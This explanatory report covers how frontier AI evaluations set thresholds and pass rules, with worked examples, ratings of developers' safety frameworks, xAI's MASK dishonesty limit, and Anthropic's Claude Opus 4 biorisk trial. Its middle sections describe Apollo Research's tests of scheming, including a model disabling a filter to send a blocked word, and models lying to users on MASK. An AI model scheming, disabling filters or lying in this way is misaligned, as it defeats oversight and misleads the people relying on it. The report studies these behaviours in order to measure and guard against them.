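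The audit measured compliance directly, so the doubts about cause and effect do not affect its main finding. It did not assess whether each switch made a treatment look better. An earlier review of similar audits, which Goldacre and colleagues summarise, reported that in eight of those audits, switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had seemed to offer more direct evidence that careful methods pay off. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) reported that four laboratories had used preregistration, large samples and open methods to study sixteen new effects, and that 86 per cent of their replication attempts succeeded. Among other problems, the paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but the researchers had not preregistered the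 ones that supported the claim in the title. Even without that fault, the project could not have shown how much preregistration contributed, because it had no comparison group working without these methods.

### The objection from weak theory

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a good theory determines which comparisons a researcher should make. If the theory is too vague to do that, a preregistered plan only records an arbitrary choice in advance, and researchers learn little from confirming the prediction.

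Defenders reply that hardly any theory is precise enough to settle which participants to exclude or which statistical model to use, so even a good theory leaves the researcher some freedom. They add that preregistration is meant to let others see how severe a test was, not to improve theories. Suppose a researcher plans to look for an effect in either direction, gets a p-value of 0.08, and then decides that only one direction was ever of interest. The p-value falls to 0.04 and the result becomes significant, but switching in this way doubles the rate of false positives from 5 to 10 per cent. Readers can detect the switch only if they have the original plan.

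The reply is sound, but the objection still limits what a plan can do for AI evaluation. If Larch's fifty hacking tasks hardly resemble real intrusions, it could register them, follow the plan exactly and still learn little about the danger.

### Preregistration in AI research

As a safeguard, machine-learning researchers have long fitted a model on one set of data, chosen between versions on a second, and measured the winner once on an unused third set, called the test set. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this still leaves researchers too many choices. In one earlier project on social media, a model could predict with nearly 100 per cent accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts. This task was easy because few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts from the same data, the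 model explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who had tried both tasks might report only the first, as a success.

Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two phases. Before training, researchers declare the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. After training but before using the test set, they record the details of the finished model, say whether they have looked at the test data, and list any changes since the first phase.

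The researchers tried the procedure on six doctoral students, who had to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice instead of listing options. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept the registered one because of the plan. When asked what they would do if the test result disappointed them, three of the six described going back to the test data, which would have inflated their final scores. A study of six people in ninety-minute sessions, with no comparison group, cannot show that the procedure improves research, but it does show how readily trained people reuse test data they are supposed to use once.

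Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI research to adopt preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results, so that policymakers can tell reliable findings from noise. As a warning from another field, they cite a cancer biology project that set out to repeat 193 experiments but managed only 50, and found effects that were on average 85 per cent smaller than in the original papers. They note that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration, apart from small initiatives such as workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021. They are more confident that preregistration has worked in other fields than the evidence from medicine, economics and psychology allows.

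Gringras, who preregistered the main study of scaffolds, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It is at least feasible at scale, because Gringras also registered a plan for a further experiment of 14,400 evaluations.

### Where the comparison with model evaluation breaks down

An AI developer has the model on its own servers, so it can run a test privately before filing the plan and running the official test, and the plan's date stamp would not reveal the private run. A psychologist cannot do this with data that participants have not yet produced. Filing the plan before training ends, as in the first phase of Hofman and colleagues' procedure, would help because the final model would not exist yet, though the developer would still know the previous model's scores.

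Developers also test repeatedly while a model changes. Suppose Larch tests ten snapshots of a dangerous model, each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one snapshot passes is then 40 per cent. Medical statisticians handle a similar problem by fixing in advance how often they will look at the data and requiring stronger evidence at each look than they would for a single one. Larch could likewise fix the number of tests, or require every late snapshot to pass. But unlike a disease in a medical trial, a model may gain new abilities during testing, such as using a tool that the plan never mentioned. A researcher would then write a new plan for a new study, but Larch might have to revise its plan in the weeks before a launch, when it has the most to gain from a more lenient one.

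Publishing a plan rarely hurts anyone in psychology, but it can be risky for AI tests. A published set of hacking tasks could end up in the next model's training data, and detailed tests on pathogens might teach the people they are meant to guard against. Larch could file its plan privately, as many scientists do until they publish, but the medical audit was possible only because outsiders could read the registered outcomes. If the tests must stay secret for good, someone other than Larch, such as a confidential registry or a regulator, has to hold the plan and compare it with what Larch did.

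The largest difference is that Larch must decide whether to release the model, and it cannot easily undo a release. When a scientist publishes, readers who notice a deviation from the plan can trust the finding less and wait for a replication. A journal that accepts a Registered Report also loses little by agreeing to publish whatever the result, whereas Larch might lose a great deal by accepting the delay that an equivalent promise would require.

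Unplanned findings also need different treatment in AI testing than in science. If the model passes the registered test and an engineer then happens to find a way to make it break into a hospital network, Larch could not reasonably dismiss the discovery as exploratory. The plan could allow late evidence to stop a release but not to clear a model that has failed. Under that rule, Larch would sometimes hold back a harmless model because of a faulty test, unless the plan also allowed it to repeat a test that had clearly malfunctioned.

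## Turning a feared harm into a capability threshold and a test

Larch's plan for its pathogen trial specifies who takes part, how long they get and who judges the cultures. But Larch hasn't explained why a gap of twenty percentage points, rather than ten or forty, counts as serious help. To justify the number, it would have to start from the harm it fears and work down to the test.

### The chain from harm to test

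*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could turn a feared harm into a capability threshold. The developer first sets a risk threshold, for example that its model must not add more than a stated number of expected deaths a year. It then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's abilities to the harm. The risk model helps the developer find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold. Evaluators then need a test that shows whether a model has reached it.

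Other industries have long had such limits. US aviation guidance, for instance, limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI developers had no comparable limits. Developers mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. A capability threshold set this way can be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences.

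A risk threshold must also specify which harms count, over what period and compared with what. If AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase, stated in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten groups a year try to attack a city with a pathogen. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. Larch decides that its model may add at most 50 expected deaths a year. This limits the total to 150, so the model may multiply each group's chance of success by at most 1.5.

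In general, if N groups each have a chance p of killing D people, and the developer tolerates T extra expected deaths, the largest acceptable factor is 1 + T/(N × p × D). The table keeps T at 50 and D at 10,000 and varies N and p.

| Groups per year | Chance of success for each | Expected deaths without the model | Largest acceptable factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.05 |
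| 10 | 0.01% | 10 | 6 |

Larch cannot tell from experience which row is right. If ten groups each had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in a year, the probability of a decade without an attack would be about 90 per cent. With a hundred such groups, it would still be 37 per cent. A decade without an attack is therefore only weak evidence for the smaller number. Intelligence agencies may know more about the groups, but Koessler and colleagues point out that the agencies have this information while the companies have the information about the models.

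Larch still has to turn the factor into a test result. Suppose the model helps with only one step of the attack, growing the pathogen, and the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each step. In Larch's trial, 20 per cent of the unaided novices grew the culture. A factor of 1.5 would raise that to 30 per cent, so the rule should have been a rise of ten percentage points, not twenty. With a hundred groups, the limit would be 21 per cent, and a trial with twenty people in each arm could not detect a rise of one point. In the last row of the table, the limit would be 120 per cent, so every model would pass, because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent.

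The actual result was 45 per cent, or 2.25 times the unaided rate. That implies 125 extra deaths a year under the first row's assumptions, 1,250 under the second's and about 12 under the third's. Larch would have to add safeguards in the first two cases but could release the model in the third.

Each link in the chain depends on further assumptions.

| Link | Larch's choice | What Larch assumes |
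|---|---|---|
| Harm to risk threshold | 50 extra expected deaths a year | The public would accept this, and one disaster is no worse than many small accidents with the same total |
| Risk threshold to capability threshold | A factor of 1.5 | The estimates of groups, chances and deaths are right, every group uses the model, and the model attracts no new groups |
| Capability threshold to test | A rise from 20% to 30% | Novices resemble attackers, the harmless task is as hard as the real one, and the model helps with no other step |

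Some of these assumptions matter as much as the number of groups. If the model encouraged five more groups to try, each with the original 0.1 per cent chance of success, it would use up the allowance of 50 deaths without making anyone more skilful. If only half the groups used the model, the model could double their chances and stay within the limit.

How much risk to tolerate is a moral choice, and regulators have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit for AI.

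Larch must also decide whether its baseline is a world without AI or one that already contains its competitors' models. If each new model were allowed to multiply the existing risk by 1.5, five successive releases would raise the expected toll from 100 to about 760. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline also includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

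### Which threshold should decide?

A risk threshold directly limits what people care about. It also lets a developer compare dangers in the same unit, so the developer does not accidentally accept far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from pathogens. Because the developer sets the threshold before estimating how much risk its model adds, managers cannot look at the estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

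They can still influence the estimate. A Larch manager who wants to launch and cannot change the figure of 50 deaths could argue that there are ten dangerous groups, not a hundred. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds increase this temptation, and that a calculation can give a convenient guess a "veneer of plausibility". One of their remedies is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack. Larch could also fix its estimates of the number of groups and their chances before the trial, along with the pass rule.

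For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because evaluators can measure abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. The worked example supports this as a way of making decisions, but it also shows that the uncertainty about the groups remains after Larch writes "ten percentage points" into its plan, and that a reader who sees only the plan will not know about it.

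### Vague wording

Most developers describe their capability thresholds in words and publish no calculation behind them. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, the threshold on weapons of mass destruction covered models that could "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds". Another concerned a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI development.

Each phrase can be read in several ways. "Help" could mean a higher chance of success, a faster attack or a cheaper one, compared with using a search engine or last year's models. On Larch's numbers, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent might or might not be "significant". People with undergraduate degrees in microbiology and civil engineering both have a technical background, but the microbiologist needs much less help with a culture. A developer could choose whichever reading gave the score it wanted. Similarly,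 "dramatic" could mean that progress doubles or increases tenfold, for a week or for a year.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* gives a similar example from OpenAI's 2023 framework, "meaningfully improved assistance", on which observers could reasonably disagree. It also cites the UK government's advice that developers define thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

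OpenAI later came closer to that standard in its threshold for AI that improves itself. One version of the threshold is met when a generation of model improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Observers could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but within a much narrower range than they could about "dramatic".

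A developer that does not know what form a danger will take may catch more with loose wording, such as "significantly help", than with a number tied to one laboratory task. But outsiders then have the same trouble checking the developer's verdict as they had checking OpenAI's verdict on Astra.

### Ratings of the published frameworks

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, which it later revised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a company did not mention scored 0 per cent, and an exemplary commitment scored 100. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The criteria fell into four equally weighted areas: identifying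 risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The second area covers risk limits and thresholds.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
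| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54 per cent overall but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but they could not improve their thresholds much this way.

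Unlike Larch, which set its limit at 50 expected deaths, no company combined severity and probability in its risk limit. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on the thresholds that trigger safeguards. None showed convincingly that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below its limit.

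The scores cover only what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues did not judge whether a threshold was in the right place, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. Their benchmark was aspirational, and scoring against it involved judgement. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence about the companies, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI assessed. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the gaps that all twelve companies share.

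### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, scored as well on risk analysis as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its framework had something theirs lacked, a simple numerical limit for releasing a model. In a draft from February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the company had listed a virology test with the threshold "X% (e.g. 15%)", beside an average expert score of 22.1 per cent. The final framework, which xAI (2025) published on 20 August, left out such thresholds for dangerous abilities. For the risk of losing control of a model, it required a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a benchmark called MASK.

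In a MASK test, evaluators first put a model in a situation that rewards lying and record its answer. They then ask it neutrally, in a separate scenario, what it believes, and check whether the first answer contradicts that belief. Anyone can compare the resulting rate with one half, so the limit easily meets the UK government's standard. But the limit is only weakly connected to catastrophe. A model that lies when a user's instructions push it to would not necessarily resist its developer's control, and a model that would resist might well answer honestly on the test. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

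The limit was also looser than it sounds, because xAI counts only outright contradictions of a consistent belief as lies. Evasive answers therefore lower the dishonesty rate. A model that evaded 55 questions out of 100 and lied on the other 45 would pass without answering any of them honestly.

Even so, xAI exceeded the limit within a week. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. xAI did not mention the limit in the card and wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That exception may be sensible, since a coding tool has fewer chances to mislead the public, but the framework xAI had adopted did not include it.

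Other models passed. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a score of 47 per cent for that model. xAI (2025) kept the MASK limit in a new version of the framework on 30 December, alongside a rule that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The second rule is more clearly connected to harm, but its questions come from an internal test that outsiders cannot repeat. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27 per cent dishonesty, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4, on a "modified version" of MASK. xAI did not explain the modification, so readers cannot tell whether the original test would have given the same figure.

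xAI (2026) removed both numerical limits and all mention of MASK from the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June. The decision to release a model now depends on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company still runs a form of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists one called "MASK-Rectified", and xAI corrected the model's MASK result five days after the card's original date. With no published limit, nobody outside can say whether such a correction affects the verdict.

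Dropping the MASK limit probably didn't increase the danger from Grok much, because meeting the limit had shown so little about that danger. But the 71.9 per cent result was an obvious breach only because the limit was a number.

### Precursor tests

A developer that tests only whether a model can carry out an attack may discover the danger too late to build safeguards. Many developers therefore test for precursors, which are simpler skills that a model is expected to acquire before the dangerous capability. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* proposes that standards bodies draw up an agreed list of the skills a model would need to have that capability. These skills would be easier to define and test for than "significant help", and would give earlier warning.

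Apollo Research, where that proposal's author works, later checked how well its own precursor tests had performed. The organisation studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024 it had built tests of two skills that scheming seemed to require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In one test, the model must notice and disable a filter in order to write an email containing a blocked word. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. All the tests came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

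Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compared precursor tests with scheming tests by running 22 models 100 times on each test. If the precursor tests gave reliable warning, there would be a precursor score below which no model did well at scheming. Apollo tried a hundred pairs of cut-offs for the precursor and scheming scores at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the claim they supported was almost trivial. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors of scheming scores, but the hard ones were useless or misleading.

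The hard versions of the tests usually depended on one unexpected insight, such as realising that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models often missed it and scored zero, though some did better on the hard scheming tests. A test may therefore give no warning of a danger even when it measures a skill the danger requires.

Apollo Research describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper, and it covers one small set of tests. The scheming tests also partly measured whether a model was inclined to scheme, not only whether it could, which would weaken the relationship even if the precursor tests were good. The result still shows that a developer should check its precursor tests against later results before using them as a trigger. It does not show that precursor tests fail for hacking or biology, where the steps may be easier to identify. Apollo Research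 recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart identified this weakness before Apollo Research measured it. They argue that a developer who relies on precursors assumes that the simpler skill is necessary for the dangerous one, and that it will emerge in training early enough for a test to catch it. Neither assumption is safe, because the two abilities might appear together, or a model might reach the dangerous one by a route no human would take. Tests of a finished model also rest on assumptions, including that evaluators have thought of every important form of attack and that a model which fails the substitute task would fail the real one.

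Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Outside experts would review the justifications. They also propose that developers still run tests whose assumptions they cannot justify, but not use those tests to argue that a model is safe. Development of high-risk systems should stop unless the reviewers judge that the assumptions very probably hold.

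That last condition is extremely demanding. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify several of the assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm on their own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly could therefore halt most frontier development. People who think the danger is great enough will accept that, but others will reject the rule because of it.

Disclosure would be useful even without the power to halt development. Larch would have to publish its estimate of ten groups with a 0.1 per cent chance each, and a counter-terrorism analyst who believed there were a hundred groups could object before the trial began. The analyst could not correct the estimate if Larch published only the ten-point rule, because the rule does not include it.

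## Turning test scores into a decision

Suppose Larch publishes its assumptions, answers the objections and sets its limit at a rise of ten percentage points. Its trial may still not show whether the model exceeds that limit. With twenty novices in each group, the trial measured a gap of 25 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about minus 3 to plus 53 points. The model could give novices no help, or it could help them five times as much as Larch allows.

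### Two errors and the burden of proof

Larch can err by clearing a dangerous model or by restricting a safe one with filters or a delay that protect nobody. A larger trial makes both errors rarer, but with the trial it has, Larch can make one rarer only by making the other more common.

The wording of the pass rule determines who bears the consequences of an unclear result. With an interval from minus 3 to 53, the trial does not show whether the gap is above or below ten points. If Larch has committed to restricting the model unless the trial shows that the gap is below ten points, it must restrict the model, losing money and depriving its customers of a useful product. Under a rule that releases the model unless the trial shows that the gap is above ten points, Larch would release it and expose the public to the risk.

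The better default depends on how bad each error would be. If wrongly clearing a model is 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting one, Larch minimises its expected losses by restricting any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is only four times as bad, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. The consequence written into the plan matters too. A filter that blocks a few legitimate biology questions is a much smaller loss than a cancelled launch, so a developer can reasonably add filters on weaker evidence than it would need to cancel a launch.

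Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

### Ruling out and failing to detect

The Larch manager who wanted to launch had argued that chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about one trial in six. That means only that the trial failed to detect an effect. To rule out a dangerous effect, the whole interval would have to lie below ten points. Even if the model gave no help, Larch would need about 250 novices in each group for an 80 per cent chance of that result.

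Anthropic had a similar problem with a laboratory pilot in 2024, in which some of the eight participants had Claude and the others had only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) rightly calls this weak evidence either way. The tasks were fairly basic and even the internet-only participants did well, which left Claude little room to make a difference.

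A narrow interval is not enough either, because it allows for chance but not for weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that fails to break into a server might still succeed if someone used a better method. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When researchers on the Naptime project gave it a better scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

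Taken strictly, this argument implies that no test could clear a model. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for misuse by people, where testers only have to draw out more of the model's capabilities than attackers could. But they think current evaluations don't do even that.

### A worked pass rule

Larch also wants to know whether its model can break into a company network without human help. It builds fourteen test networks and decides to clear the model if the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's success rate is below 20 per cent. The upper bound is the highest true success rate that is reasonably consistent with the result. If the model fails all *n* tasks, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the success rate at which a model would fail every task only one time in twenty.

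| Successes in 14 tasks | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | Clear |
| 1 | 30% | Restrict |
| 2 | 39% | Restrict |

The model succeeds twice, so Larch has to add safeguards. An engineer then reads the two transcripts. In one, the model finished six minutes after the intended time limit, which nobody had enforced. In the other, it reached the target file but set off an alarm that a real company might have noticed. Each is a fair reason to call that run a failure. Larch rescores both runs as failures, which leaves no successes in fourteen tasks. The bound falls to 19 per cent, and Larch releases the model. If Larch had left the two runs out instead, it would have had no successes in twelve tasks and a bound of 22 per cent, which is too high to clear the model.

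A few rules in the evaluation plan would have settled these questions. The software would stop every run after eight hours. Reaching the file would count as a success even if an alarm sounded. If equipment malfunctioned, Larch would repeat the run on a spare network, whether the model had succeeded or failed. In any dispute the plan did not cover, the original score would decide the verdict and Larch would publish the alternative beside it. The alarm rule may be wrong, since some intruders who set off an alarm would be caught, but Larch would have chosen it before knowing how it would affect the verdict.

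The plan can also show how often the rule will give the wrong decision. The table compares the fourteen-task test with a sixty-task test that uses the same 20 per cent limit.

| Number of tasks | Most successes that still clear the model | Chance of clearing a model with a true success rate of 20% | Chance of restricting a model with a true success rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4% | 51% |
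| 60 | 6 | 3% | 3% |

The short test protects the public well, but it restricts about half of the models comfortably within the limit. If Larch reversed the burden of proof and restricted a model only when the lower bound was above 20 per cent, safeguards would require six successes in fourteen. A model that succeeded 40 per cent of the time, twice the limit, would then avoid safeguards in about half of all tests. With one to five successes, the verdict depends entirely on where Larch places the burden of proof.

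These figures assume that the tasks are independent and resemble the intrusions Larch fears. If all fourteen networks have the same kind of defence, fourteen failures may show only that the model cannot get past that defence.

### Two lines and a safety margin

If a developer uses a single threshold, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model needs expensive safeguards. The developer can instead set two thresholds, so that a score below the lower one clears the model and a score above the upper one triggers action. Scores between the two fall in a grey zone, where the evidence isn't strong either way.

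In its report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguished "rule-out" evaluations, meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, meant to show that it is above one. It set cutoffs of both kinds for two long virology exercises. A score below 50 per cent counted towards ruling out the need for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, a score above 80 per cent counted towards ruling it in, and anything between meant that more evaluation was needed. Anthropic had used the same cutoffs for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

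| Model | Virology scores | Position | Safeguards applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.7% (one exercise) | Between the lines | Ordinary |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% and 63.5% | Between the lines | Ordinary |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% and 72% | Above the upper line on one exercise | Stricter |

None of the three models scored below the lower line, yet Anthropic released two of them with ordinary safeguards after weighing its other tests. It noted that Sonnet 4 scored below the upper line, but that score alone could not clear the model. Two lines limit discretion only if the plan also specifies what to do when a score falls between them. Larch could commit to keeping its safeguards on until the model passes a named second test.

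The lower line should also leave a margin for abilities that testers missed and for improvements that people make after release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to consider whether a model might reach a threshold if better methods became widely available, unless those methods were a surprising advance. The triggers for a new full assessment included a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms, and six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

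The amount of testing required rises quickly as such margins grow. If Larch expects better tools to double its model's success rate, it should lower its line from 20 to 10 per cent, and the model would have to fail 29 tasks in a row to be cleared. If Larch expects an improvement as large as Naptime's first result, about fourteenfold, the line falls to 1.4 per cent and the model would have to fail more than 200 in a row.

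Nobody knows in advance how large a buffer will be enough. Anthropic's first policy called for one covering a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not support confident predictions. A buffer can also fail if a model's abilities grow too quickly between tests.

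### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Outside contractors, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

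| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors in their plans.

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic had already published both figures in February 2025 in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it did not choose them to suit Opus 4's result. That report also gave a "pre-registered" sign that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, which was an average score of 80 per cent among people using it. A reader in the online discussion *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* welcomed such numbers but asked why they were missing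 from the policy.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The trial's groups were small, which supports that judgement. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.7. If they are 95 per cent margins, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Either way, the trial could not show that the true ratio was below 2.8. Sonnet 4's interval would reach about 2.6 on the first reading and 3.0 on the second, so that model might also have failed a rule requiring the whole interval to be below 2.8. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the released one.

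The grading changed while the limits stayed the same. Anthropic originally reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. If Opus 4's ratio would have been higher under the old rubric by the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well over the lower limit. The new rubric may be better, and the two models' ratios might not have shifted equally. But fixing a limit in advance does not settle much if a later change in scoring can still move the ratio by about a quarter.

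The upper limit had a different fault, which was that no model could have reached it unless the rubric allowed scores above 100 per cent. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, pointed out that five times a baseline of 25 per cent is 125 per cent. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests how this happened. The company had worked out the figure of 5 for a "real-world" trial, where unaided success might be rare, and then used a similar limit for written plans. It called this conservative, but it made the upper limit less cautious. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, called the trial's thresholds "absurd".

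Other evidence favoured caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers said the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. But Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

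Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. These included tighter security against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards and that it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the "first real test" of the company's policy.

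Anthropic faced an easier test than it might have. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had warned that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, and it decided to prepare them for its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary. The cautious verdict therefore required no long delay at launch. The remaining drawbacks were mainly extra computing and some wrongly blocked questions, and vetted customers could get exemptions. The episode shows that deciding early to build safeguards makes it easier to act on an unclear result. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model for months given the same result.

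Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Those positions are consistent if the developer bears the burden of proof. A model less capable than Opus 4 can still be dangerous, and Stein-Perlman objected more to the clearance of Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had set thresholds for many tests without explaining which of them determined the result.

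### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish a safe one from a dangerous one. A model that fails an easy biology test probably cannot guide someone through a harder real task, but a model that passes may not be able to either, because the test leaves out laboratory skill, equipment and persistence. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer help establish whether any of them has this ability.

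The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can fix problems in laboratory procedures. Anthropic treated the expert average of 22.1 per cent as the test's threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached it, so the test could not be used to clear Opus 4.

A developer can respond by building a harder test, but that takes time and may require trials in real laboratories. It can also compare the new model with the last one, which takes less work but can hide a gradual rise in ability. Anthropic compared two models on a set of creative biology questions that had no agreed pass mark. Opus 4 scored 45 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. But the test's makers expected human experts to score only about 10 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", and did not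 rely on the test as strong evidence that the model was below the higher threshold. If Larch allowed each new model to score five points more than the last, scores could rise by thirty points over six models without any model failing.

Developers can also keep using a saturated test. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, a valid way to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic's next report again listed a threshold for the test without mentioning the earlier statement. Opus 4 matched or beat humans on three of the four parts but missed the threshold because it was poor at reading scientific figures.

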